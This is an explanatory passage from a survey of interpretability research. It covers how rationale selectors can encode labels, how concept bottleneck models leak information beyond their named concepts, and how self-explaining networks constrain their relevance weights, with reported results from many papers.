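The underlying cause is the shape of the objective. Let p be the probability that the selector chooses sentence 1. For a fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in p. With the losses in the table, it is 20 − 19p for the predictor fitted to sentence 1 and 2 + 8p for the other. If the predictor always adapts to the selector, the loss follows whichever line is lower, rising from 2 at p = 0 to about 7.3 at p = 2/3, then falling to 1 at p = 1. The minimum of several straight lines is always concave, so it can have low points at both ends and a hump between them. Training lowers the loss in small steps, so it cannot cross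 the hump.

Concavity makes such a trap possible but does not guarantee one. If the predictor had learned to read both sentences, its loss would be 1 on the first and 2 on the second, and the curve would be the straight line 2 − p, which slopes down all the way to sentence 1. Training on random subsets, as REAL-X does, should therefore help with interlocking too.

The paper's fix, A2R, adds a second predictor that reads every sentence, weighted by attention. Under certain conditions, the loss of an attention model is convex, or bowl-shaped, and has no such trap, but its lowest point may put more weight on the worse sentence because a mixture of both contains more information than either alone. A2R is meant to combine the strengths of the two designs. The same weights determine the attention and the selection, the selector learns through the attention-based predictor, and a penalty applies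 when the two predictors disagree. After training, only the predictor that reads the selected text is used.

To test A2R, the researchers induced interlocking. They first trained the predictor on the opening sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance, and then trained the whole model to rate smell. With 20 passes of the initial training, the basic 2016 design selected the opening sentence in 80.5 percent of reviews, with an F1 of 11.0 percent and an accuracy of 76.8 percent. A2R selected it in 41.5 percent, with an F1 of 46.3 percent and an accuracy of 80.0 percent.

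On the palate rating task, both designs failed, with an F1 of 0.6 percent. The attention model also failed on its own, despite its convex loss. The researchers suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small for training to correct it. Without the misleading start, A2R raised F1 on palate from 51.0 to 58.0 percent, and accuracy barely changed.

### Adding an opponent

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the words the selector dropped. The selector's loss then includes the penalty

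max(loss from kept words − loss from dropped words + h, 0)

The penalty disappears once the dropped words predict the label worse than the kept words by a margin of h. This approach, called complement control, can detect the exclusive-or code. If the position of the visible bit reveals the label, so does the position of the dropped bit, so the third network can use that position to predict the label, and the selector is penalized.

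Complement control reduced accuracy most where encoding had been worst. On the passages about a beer's appearance, it cut the label-aware selector's accuracy from 87.0 to 85.3 percent, while the accuracy of predictions from the dropped words fell from 85.8 to 73.6 percent. Some of the lost 1.7 points had probably come from the selector signalling the label to the predictor. Accuracy rose from 81.4 to 82.9 percent for the 2016 design, which had shown no clear encoding on these passages.

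On full reviews, with 10 percent of the words kept, the label-aware selector's accuracy fell from 87.1 to 86.2 percent. The share of its chosen words that people had also marked rose from 68.4 to 85.7 percent.

The third network pushes the selector to keep any word that predicts the label, even if the correlation is spurious. In one example, the task was to identify the relation between "software" and "company" in a sentence about working for a software company to pay off college loans. The model's rationale included "loans", presumably because the word happened to correlate with a label. Complement control can also fail to stop the selector from hiding a deciding feature. In the three-bit example, c and the bit that doesn't affect the label don't predict the label by themselves, so the selector can drop both without a penalty if h is modest.

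*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) sets up a different game, with two competing selectors for each possible label. Both are trained to find evidence for that label, whether or not it is correct. For the label "negative", one selector works on negative reviews and the other on positive ones. A third network, the discriminator, sees only the selected words and judges which kind of review they came from. Training rewards the first selector when the discriminator is right and the second when it is wrong.

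Commas are useless in this game because both selectors can find them. But suppose "undrinkable" appears in 10 percent of negative reviews and 1 percent of positive ones. The second selector can show the word in at most 1 percent of its reviews, so it cannot match a first selector that shows it more often. Chang and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to select words that are more common under the given label. The proof assumes that, for a given label, words appear independently of one another and the selectors choose them independently.

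With about a tenth of the words selected, the game had a higher F1 than the 2016 design on appearance (59.9 percent against 56.2) and palate (50.9 against 47.5), but a lower F1 on smell (40.1 against 57.3). The researchers point out that the passages people had marked about smell often mixed praise and complaints, so a selector that picked out only one of these would miss part of each passage. It then sometimes filled its quota with words about other aspects. The main comparisons did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear how much the game reduces predictive accuracy.

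The game also changes the explanation's content, because the model selects evidence for each possible rating. For one beer, it selected a description of the long-lasting head as evidence for a positive rating and "really light body like water" as evidence for a negative one. Seeing both can be useful, but readers still can't tell which evidence decided the prediction.

### Sharing an encoder

Extra players make training more complicated. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes Folded Rationalization, a method in which the selector and predictor share one encoder, the network that turns words into hidden states, and differ only in their final layers.

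In the basic design, the predictor learned faster than the selector, so it could overfit to senseless rationales before the selector had improved. The design worked best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. Sharing an encoder keeps the two learning at a similar pace without this tuning.

Sharing an encoder between the selector and the predictor also makes simple codes harder to use. To select well from a full review, the encoder has to learn that a comma adds nothing about the label. The predictor uses the same encoder, so it then can't distinguish one meaningless rationale from another. Liu and colleagues prove that, at the ideal optimum, the predictor gives the same output for any two rationales made entirely of uninformative words, meaning words that add nothing about the label whatever other words are visible. The theorem therefore does not rule out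 codes built from informative words, and real training does not reach the ideal optimum.

| Reviews | Accuracy, basic | Accuracy, shared encoder | F1, basic | F1, shared encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 84.0% | 87.2% | 72.3% | 82.8% |
| Beer smell | 85.2% | 88.6% | 58.1% | 73.4% |
| Beer palate | 90.0% | 89.7% | 65.5% | 67.0% |
| Hotel location | 97.5% | 93.5% | 47.1% | 57.1% |
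| Hotel service | 97.5% | 94.5% | 33.5% | 44.8% |
| Hotel cleanliness | 96.0% | 96.0% | 31.6% | 38.7% |

Rationales improved on all six tasks, but accuracy fell by three or four points on two of the hotel tasks. A2R did worse in the same comparison, with 87.5 percent accuracy on hotel location. Liu and colleagues had rebuilt A2R to select individual words, so it may have kept its accuracy in earlier tests because it selected whole sentences.

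They also taught the selector, before joint training, to signal a review's label by keeping or dropping its first word. In the strongest version of this test, the basic design had 87.6 percent accuracy and a rationale F1 of 8.8 percent, while Folded Rationalization had 84.8 percent accuracy and a rationale F1 of 51.0 percent. Choosing between them by accuracy would have favored the basic design, even though its rationales were almost useless.

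### Disturbing what the predictor receives

Another approach keeps both networks but adds noise to the words the selector passes to the predictor. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) replaces some of the selected words with random ones, only during training. Words with a low TF-IDF score are more likely to be replaced. The score is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in others, so words such as "the" are likely to change before the predictor sees them, which makes them unreliable as signals.

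They tested this on a version of A2R built around BERT. In the table, "Movies, large training set" is a benchmark they assembled from existing film reviews. In MultiRC, the model answers questions about short passages, and in FEVER, it judges whether evidence supports a claim.

| Task | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, noise | F1, no noise | F1, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies, large training set | 82.4% | 87.9% | 27.6% | 33.3% |
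| Movies, small training set | 84.0% | 85.7% | 36.4% | 38.6% |
| MultiRC | 66.1% | 66.4% | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| FEVER | 82.1% | 78.2% | 36.7% | 39.5% |

Noise improved the rationales on every task. It also improved accuracy on every task except FEVER, where accuracy fell by 3.9 points. Results varied considerably between training runs, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain.

The experiments also support the idea that stronger selectors are more prone to degenerate rationales. On the large film benchmark without noise, a selector that could adjust all of BERT's parameters had an F1 of 27.6 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for one that kept them fixed. With noise, the adjustable selector did better, with 33.3 percent compared with 30.5 percent.

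Noise can also discourage the model from selecting useful words. From the phrase "the film is cast perfectly", the model left out "film", a common word in reviews that people had marked as part of the reason. The method also replaces words without changing their positions, so the selector could still signal to the predictor through the positions of the words it selects.

Multiple imputation also hides which features the selector dropped, whereas the usual placeholders reveal them. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) fills the gaps with plausible values drawn from a model of the data, then averages the predictions over several draws. In the exclusive-or task, a coin flip would replace the hidden bit. The predictor would always receive two bits, with no indication of which was real, so the code would fail.

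Senetaire and colleagues also criticise REAL-X's use of a constant placeholder, because the ideal predictor for inputs containing it has abrupt jumps that a neural network finds hard to learn, and because a zero can be mistaken for a real value. Jethani and colleagues had recommended a constant outside the range of the data, though they used zero in their experiments. When Senetaire and colleagues tried constants from −10 to 9 on one of the artificial tasks, performance dropped sharply for those below −1 or above 1.

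They then placed a handwritten digit beside a picture of clothing and asked for the digit. Any pixel selected from the clothing counted as a mistake. With about 10 percent of the pixels selected, multiple imputation made fewer such mistakes than constant placeholders, with or without REAL-X's separate training, and accuracy remained high. But when the task was to detect a smile in photographs of faces, multiple imputation did about as well as a constant.

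The main drawback of imputation is that it needs a second model to generate realistic values, which is difficult to build for complex data. Simpler versions copy the missing values from other examples at random. Even perfect imputation would not reveal every deciding feature, because the averaged prediction would equal the probability of the label given the visible values. REAL-X's predictor estimates the same probability, so both methods could hide c in the three-bit example.

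### Correlations that selection creates

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* reports that cleaning the training data does not remove the problem. In its experiment, a selector was trained only to keep about 10 percent of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy, so its choices were essentially random. A predictor trained on these snippets still reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 percent on the same snippets. The paper concludes that the snippets contained little real sentiment and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns created by the selection.

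Overfitting may explain much of this result. The 95 percent figure is for training reviews, and the predictor was much less accurate on new ones, as expected if it had memorised snippets. The 58 percent figure may also be too low, because the network that produced it was trained on full reviews, not fragments. The experiment shows how easily a predictor can fit senseless rationales, but it is weaker evidence that selection created a lasting code.

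The researchers also trained an attacker, a network that selects words to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a selected comma means a bad review, the attacker can select commas from good reviews to flip the prediction. It succeeded very often against the basic design. Some of these successes might have come from real evidence for the other label, such as a complaint in a favourable review, though the researchers interpret them as signs that the predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

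The A2I correction trains the predictor to give even odds whenever it sees the attacker's selection. This could in principle weaken real evidence too. If a word of praise appeared equally often in good and bad reviews, the predictor would be trained to call it positive in good reviews and to give even odds in bad ones, so its confidence would average 75 percent. Real praise is more common in good reviews, so the confidence should be higher.

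With A2I, the attacker succeeded about half the time, which is close to chance. With about 10 percent of the words selected, the basic design's F1 on beer appearance rose from 48.8 to 57.8 percent and its accuracy from 79.7 to 82.8 percent. In each of nine beer settings, F1 rose and accuracy did not fall. On hotel service, F1 rose from 33.5 to 47.1 percent, while accuracy fell from 97.5 to 97.0 percent.

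A2I also improved the rationales of Folded Rationalization in all twelve beer and hotel settings, which suggests that a shared encoder had not solved the whole problem. Accuracy fell in three of those settings, by at most 1.2 points. Some of the gains were small, and all the text experiments with these networks used a single random seed, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

### What readers take a rationale to mean

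A rationale can be free of signals and still not mean what readers think it means. According to Storek and colleagues' summary of a 2021 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, any selector powerful enough to represent the label well internally can produce degenerate rationales. Biases the networks already have, for instance from earlier training on other text, can have the same effect. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* also draws on that work to require that an explanation fit its "social attribution", the reasons people will read into it.

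A selector might read a whole film review, classify it as negative based on the last paragraph, and then pick out "acting is wooden". The predictor reads only those three words and uses their ordinary meaning. If the phrase were missing from the review, the selector might pick another complaint, and the prediction would stay the same. Yet a reader would naturally infer that the acting decided the verdict and that the prediction would have been more favourable for a better-acted film.

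*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* acknowledges that a black-box selector may not choose words that caused the decision. It suggests that A2R's attention weights could make the selector easier to interpret. Like other attention weights, though, they could show which words the selector weighted most without showing why.

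## Does predicting through named concepts keep explanations faithful?

A concept bottleneck model reports the same list of concepts for every input, so unlike a selector, it can't reveal the answer through its choice of what to show. But it can still leak information about the answer, because the number it gives each concept can encode information beyond the named concept.

### A bird classifier with a bottleneck

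*Concept Bottleneck Models* tested the design on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. A concept network takes a photograph and scores 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. A label network then predicts the species from those scores alone. In the bird model, the label network was a single layer that gave every concept a weight for every species, so anyone could look up which concepts counted towards "crow".

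There are three ways to train the two networks. In the table, L_C is the loss on the concepts and L_Y is the loss on the label.

| Training | Concept network minimises | Label network minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c), then stays fixed | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) | The same sum |

In independent training, f learns from the true concepts but receives g's predictions when the model is in use. Sequential training lets f adjust to g's typical mistakes. Joint training also adjusts g's scores to improve f's predictions, and a low λ means there is little penalty when those scores move away from the human labels.

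The other task was grading knee arthritis from X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The knee errors below are root mean square errors, which measure the typical distance from the right value. The ordinary network did not produce concept scores, so the researchers fitted linear models to predict the concepts from its internal features.

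| Training | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the knee task, there was little sign of a trade-off, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the ordinary network. On the bird task, the bottleneck raised species error by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than six with the other two schemes. A network that predicted concepts and species side by side had the lowest species error, 16.2 percent, but changing its concept scores would not change its species prediction.

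With a bottleneck, a person can correct a concept and the model will update its prediction. If a radiologist sees that an apparent bone spur is an image artefact, they can change that score and get a new grade. Researchers call this an intervention, and it is a large part of the design's appeal.

The bird labels make it easy for a concept network to take a shortcut. The researchers replaced each photograph's labels with the majority for its species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. A network could therefore recognise a crow first and then fill in the attributes that crows have, so its score for black wings could be accurate without being based on the wings. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affect a score. In their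 maps, the score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the score for leg colour did not depend on the leg. They caution that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

### How a score carries extra information

Suppose crows and grackles are equally common, both have black wings, and "black wings" is the only concept on the list. Leakage could then happen like this:

1. The true concept is "present" for both birds, so a label network that knew only this would be right half the time.
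2. The concept network sees the whole photograph, including the grackle's longer tail. It scores crows at 0.99 and grackles at 0.51.
3. Both scores are above 0.5, so both read as "present", and concept accuracy is 100 percent.
4. The label network learns that a score above 0.75 means a crow, and it is always right.

The model gives "black wings" as its reason for both birds, although the wings cannot tell them apart.

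The training objective can reward leakage. With the standard classification loss, scoring grackles at 0.51 instead of 0.99 raises the average concept loss by 0.33, while the species loss falls from 0.69 to almost zero. Leakage therefore lowers the total loss when λ is below about 2. Smaller gaps between the scores add less to the concept loss, so leakage can lower the total at higher values of λ. The limit is about 15 with scores of 0.99 and 0.90, and about 137 with 0.99 and 0.98, provided the label network can amplify the difference. The joint bird model used a λ of 0.01.

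The design assumes that the label is independent of the input given the true concepts, or y ⊥ x | c. In other words, someone who knew the true concepts would learn nothing more about the species from the photograph. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, note that this condition often fails on real problems. In the example, it fails because the tail distinguishes the birds and is not on the list. They measure leakage as

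I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where ĉ stands for the predicted scores and H for uncertainty. For the crow and the grackle, the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty and the score removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit. The formula resembles Puli and colleagues' measure of encoding, with the concept scores in place of the selector's choice.

### Useless concepts that predict well

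Leakage does not require joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a concept network to recognise 4s and 5s. A second network used the concept network's two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. Because no image contained a 4 or a 5, the second network should have been right 50 percent of the time. It was right 69 percent of the time, even though the concept network had never seen the odd and even labels.

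The concept score for "4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it contains some information about the shape of every digit. The score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and an image's position along that direction alone predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 86 percent accuracy.

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the effect with points on a plane. The concept was which side of a line a point fell on. Each side had one cluster of points for each label, at different distances from the line, so knowing the side didn't help predict the label. A classifier that received the concept scores was still 85.6 percent accurate. When the researchers rounded the scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to 49.5 percent. In a version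 where the concept was absent for every point, rounding reduced accuracy from 98.1 to 47.4 percent.

These results limit what we can infer from a predictive concept score. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease partly from "increased tremors". Even if the tremor score is highly predictive, tremors themselves might be only weakly correlated with the disease in the data.

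### Why joint training makes leakage worse

In sequential training, the extra information is only a by-product of learning the concepts, whereas joint training rewards it directly.

Margeloiu and colleagues trained knee models that had only one concept each. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts, so the single concept evidently carried much more information than its own value. Errors ranged from 0.56 to 0.76 for sequential models and from 0.58 to 0.79 for independent ones, much closer to the errors from the true values. Even the independent models did slightly better than predictions from the true value in six of the ten cases, which suggests that their concepts also carried a little extra information.

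Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial task in which the label was positive when at least two of three numbers were positive. The sign of each number was a concept, but they left out the third concept. When the first two signs disagree, the label depends entirely on the third, so the best possible AUROC from the true values of the first two concepts is 0.875. A jointly trained model with only those two concepts scored 0.999. Each of its concept scores also predicted the missing sign, with an AUROC of about 0.75.

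The researchers added an unlabelled unit to the bottleneck to hold the missing information. The unit did not consistently learn the missing concept, and the two named scores still contained information about other concepts.

### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy cannot detect leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared two models of the same image task, one with a λ of 0.1 and the other with a λ of 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones, the first model lost no accuracy, but the second ended up 67 percentage points less accurate than a label network trained on true concepts. The second model's label predictions relied on extra information encoded in its predicted concepts, which the true values did not contain.

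They propose two scores. Concepts-task leakage measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)), averaged over the concepts

Interconcept leakage is the same comparison applied to what two concepts reveal about each other. Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the accuracy lost when true concepts replaced predicted ones ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an earlier measure. Both new scores were close to zero for models with yes-or-no concepts.

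Parisini and colleagues then used the scores to look for causes of leakage. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a label network too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine, because the concept scores had to make up for what the network could not compute. Raising λ reduced leakage, but only to a minimum above zero, and values above about 10 tended to make the model worse at learning the task. This fits the crow and grackle calculation, in which a small enough gap between scores remains worthwhile at almost any λ.

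Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data with a known amount of leakage. The measure generally changed in the expected direction, but the estimates depended on the classifier used to compute them, and some were negative, although an amount of information cannot be negative.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checks for leakage more simply, by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. The paper's own design, which models how concepts depend on each other, showed no sign of leakage. A "label-free" model, which doesn't need people to label concepts for each image, leaked strongly because its final layer uses continuous scores.

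### Rounding the scores to yes or no

The most direct remedy is to round each score before passing it to the label network. In the bird example, 0.99 and 0.51 both become 1, so the network receives the same input for the crow and the grackle.

Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept was ambiguous for every point with one of the two labels. Rounded concepts gave only 51.9 percent accuracy. They then ran the concept network many times with random neurons switched off, rounded the result each time and averaged the rounded values. Accuracy rose to 95.2 percent, but stayed near 50 percent on the datasets with useless concepts.

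They consider this a way to keep uncertainty without leakage. By Makonnen and colleagues' measure, however, the averaged votes do leak, because they contain information about the label that the true concept does not. Whether that is a fault depends on how the user reads the number. A user would understand the prediction if they read 0.5 as "the model can't tell", but not if they read it as a property of the object.

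Rounding each concept to yes or no doesn't guarantee that the bottleneck carries only the named concepts, either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the digit images. Each answer places the image on one side of a boundary, and together the answers narrow down where it lies.

### Concept embeddings

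Other designers have gone in the opposite direction and given each concept more room. A concept embedding model produces two vectors for every concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". It also predicts the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on

p × (vector for present) + (1 − p) × (vector for absent)

The concept loss applies only to p, so the vectors can contain almost anything else about the image. These models often match the accuracy of ordinary networks. According to Parisini and colleagues, when earlier work removed up to 90 percent of the concepts from the bird task, the accuracy of concept embedding models stayed essentially the same. The listed concepts therefore can't have been the main source of that accuracy.

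*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared several designs on one random seed and found concepts-task leakage of 0.098 for concept embeddings and 0.052 for a standard bottleneck. An energy-based design, which scores how well concepts and labels fit together, had leakage of only 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image, not from its concepts. A low leakage score can therefore mean that the concepts play no part in the prediction.

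Concept embedding models often become more accurate when a person corrects their predicted concepts, partly because training randomly replaces some predicted concepts with true ones. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, this training also made the vector for a concept's correct value contain more information about the label than the vector for the wrong value. Correcting the concept switches the model to the more informative vector, so accuracy can improve for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

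### Finding the leak with decision trees

In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) allow some leakage but make it visible. They first train a decision tree on the true yes-or-no concepts, which gives a set of rules with no leakage. They then try to split the examples at each leaf further, using the predicted probabilities of the concepts that led to that leaf. The minimum number of examples per branch is no lower than before, so any further split has to come from the extra information in the probabilities.

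Crows and grackles would both reach the leaf "black wings: yes". The second stage might then add the rule "black wings above 0.75", which separates them. This split lowers uncertainty by one bit, which is the measure of leakage at that leaf. A user can see which predictions depend on leaked information and which follow from the concepts alone.

The new rule still doesn't explain why one bird scored higher than the other. The researchers adjust the probabilities to match how often the concept is present, so that a rule about a score at least describes the model's confidence. They warn that with joint training, the scores no longer represent confidence and the rules are harder to understand.

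### A penalty on extra information

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the usual objective requires each score to contain information about its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. They add a penalty, with weight γ, on the distance between the score and a fixed target, which for a yes-or-no concept is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If crows and grackles share a concept, their scores for it would both be pulled towards 3. The model also adds random noise to the scores, which blurs any small differences that remain.

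They tested this with incomplete concept lists. In MPI3D, a set of pictures of simple objects, the task was to name an object's shape from other properties of the picture. They withheld some of the relevant properties and measured leakage by estimating what share of the uncertainty about them the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts revealed.

| Model | Leakage, MPI3D | Accuracy, MPI3D | Leakage, birds | Accuracy, birds |
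|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embeddings | 43.2% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Penalty, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Penalty, medium γ | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Penalty, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the standard model was almost perfect at a task that its concepts barely help with. When the penalty removed the leakage, the model also lost about three quarters of its accuracy. On birds, the strongest penalty lowered task accuracy by about four points and concept accuracy from 96.3 to 95.8 percent. The differences in leakage on birds are small compared with the variation between runs.

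The leakage figures can also be too low. On another set of pictures, where the withheld properties were the colours of the floor and walls, a low γ reduced measured leakage from 18.1 to 2.5 percent while accuracy stayed at 100 percent, but a high γ reduced accuracy to 30.1 percent. The model with a low γ must therefore still have been passing on the object's shape, which the measure did not track.

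Almudévar and colleagues say that the accuracy their method loses should not count against it, since that accuracy came from information outside the concepts. If so, earlier bottlenecks seemed to avoid the trade-off partly because of this leakage. How much accuracy a bottleneck without leakage loses depends mainly on how complete its list of concepts is.

### The case for leakage

In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argued in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Labelling concepts is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. For example, a model that can't tell whether an animal has scales will struggle to recognise reptiles. If the list is incomplete, a model can be accurate only if information from outside the list reaches the label network.

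Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means the model retains everything in the input that helps predict the label but is missing from the concepts. Localisation means the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that changes when someone corrects that concept. Training encourages both by adding an intervention loss, the prediction loss after the true concepts replace all the predicted ones.

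The main experiment reduced the bird task to 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck reached 47.6 percent accuracy. A hybrid model that added 500 unlabelled units to the 22 concept scores reached 73.3 percent when trained with the intervention loss. It predicted the concepts about as well as the bottleneck did (AUROC of 0.937 compared with 0.939), and its accuracy rose as the researchers corrected more concepts. Without the intervention loss, corrections had little effect on large hybrid models.

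Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of its five with the independent model. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, and a hybrid without the intervention loss shared only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore asks why anyone should call the independent model interpretable but not the hybrid.

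One answer is that the five largest weights can leave out most of the calculation, since five hundred small weights can together outweigh them. The hybrid's gain of almost 26 points came from something other than the 22 concepts. The paper argues that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But that model's predictions, including the wrong ones, follow entirely from the concepts it lists, even though those concepts can't fully explain the true species. The hybrid is right more often, but its concepts explain its predictions less completely.

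The defence is stronger on usefulness. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people were unwilling to give up accuracy for interpretability, and a partial explanation of a good prediction may well be more useful than a full explanation of a poor one. A hybrid also keeps the extra information in separate units, so a user can know that it exists. Information that leaks into a named score is harder to notice, and correcting the score can damage it. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, with tumour grade as one of its concepts. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment changes, but none of the concepts covers this, so the model may encode it in the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade could then change the recommendation in a way unrelated to grade.

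### When corrections make predictions worse

Four months later, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that a model can come arbitrarily close to satisfying both conditions while a correction makes its predictions arbitrarily worse.

The problem is that the label network learns to use the concept scores and the unlabelled units together. Suppose the unlabelled units detect a kind of lighting in which the score for black wings is usually wrong, and the label network has learned to reverse the score in that light. If a person corrects the score, the units still detect the lighting, so the label network reverses the corrected score.

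The intervention loss covers only the case where someone has corrected every concept, but in practice people check a few. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid bird models on 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 slightly improved predictions on average. But in 91.2 percent of the sequences, the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Such sequences were more common for lists that revealed less about the species.

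They then added a penalty for any single correction that increases the loss. The share of harmful sequences fell to 51.4 percent, and the average worst increase in loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy hardly changed (78.1 percent, compared with 77.9 percent for a hybrid trained without either addition), but the concept scores became slightly less accurate. The random orders may not represent real use, since an expert would probably start with the concepts that look most wrong or matter most.

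## What happens when training forces the explanation into a set form?

Concept bottlenecks depend on people to choose and label the concepts. A self-explaining neural network (SENN) can learn its own concepts, and it also computes a weight for each one on each input. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) gave the network the form of a linear formula, which is easy to read, while aiming for the accuracy of a deep network. The form alone guarantees very little, so they added a penalty that makes the network behave like the formula.

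### A linear formula with changing weights

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the weight on past arrests is 0.5, one more arrest always raises the score by 0.5. A SENN keeps the sum but lets the weights depend on the input:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) is how strongly concept i is present in the input x, and θᵢ(x) is that concept's relevance to the prediction. The explanation is the list of k concepts with their relevances, so k should be small.

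The concepts can be the raw features, measurements experts designed, or patterns the network learns. When the network learns concepts from images, it must be able to reconstruct each image from a few concept scores. The user then sees the training images that score highest on each concept and has to work out what they have in common. On handwritten digits, one learned concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s.

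A model can have this form and still explain nothing. Suppose there is one concept and it equals 1 for every input. Then f(x) = θ(x), and θ can be any neural network. The explanation would be a concept present in every input, with a relevance equal to the prediction. With two such concepts, a prediction of 5 could split into relevances of 5 and 0, 0 and 5, or 105 and −100, all with the same prediction loss.

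An explanation can be misleading even when its concepts are meaningful. Whenever the first concept, h₁(x), is not zero, a network can set that concept's relevance, θ₁(x), to f(x)/h₁(x) and every other relevance to zero. The explanation then attributes the whole prediction, f(x), to the first concept, whatever the network used to compute it.

### Making the relevances act like weights

A relevance weight is useful because people can use it to predict what will happen if a feature changes. Suppose a model has one feature x and reports a relevance of θ(x) = x, so its prediction is θ(x)·x = x². At x = 3, the reported relevance is 3, and a reader would expect a small increase in x to raise the prediction by three times as much. The prediction would rise by six times as much, because the relevance also grows with x.

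Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola penalise this mismatch:

penalty = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

∇f(x) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the input, and J(x) describes how the concepts respond to small changes in the input. θ(x)ᵀJ(x) is therefore the gradient the prediction would have if the relevances stayed fixed. In the x² example, the real slope is 6 and the reported slope is 3, so the penalty is 3.

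The penalty also discourages the constant concept. Such a concept does not change with the input, so J is zero and the penalty equals the size of the prediction's gradient. The model could then reduce the penalty to zero only by giving nearby inputs the same output.

Training minimises the sum of the prediction loss, λ times this penalty, and a term for learning the concepts. With a single raw feature, a penalty of zero would allow only a straight line through the origin, possibly with a change of slope there. With many features, the relevances can still differ between distant inputs, so the network can be more flexible than a linear model.

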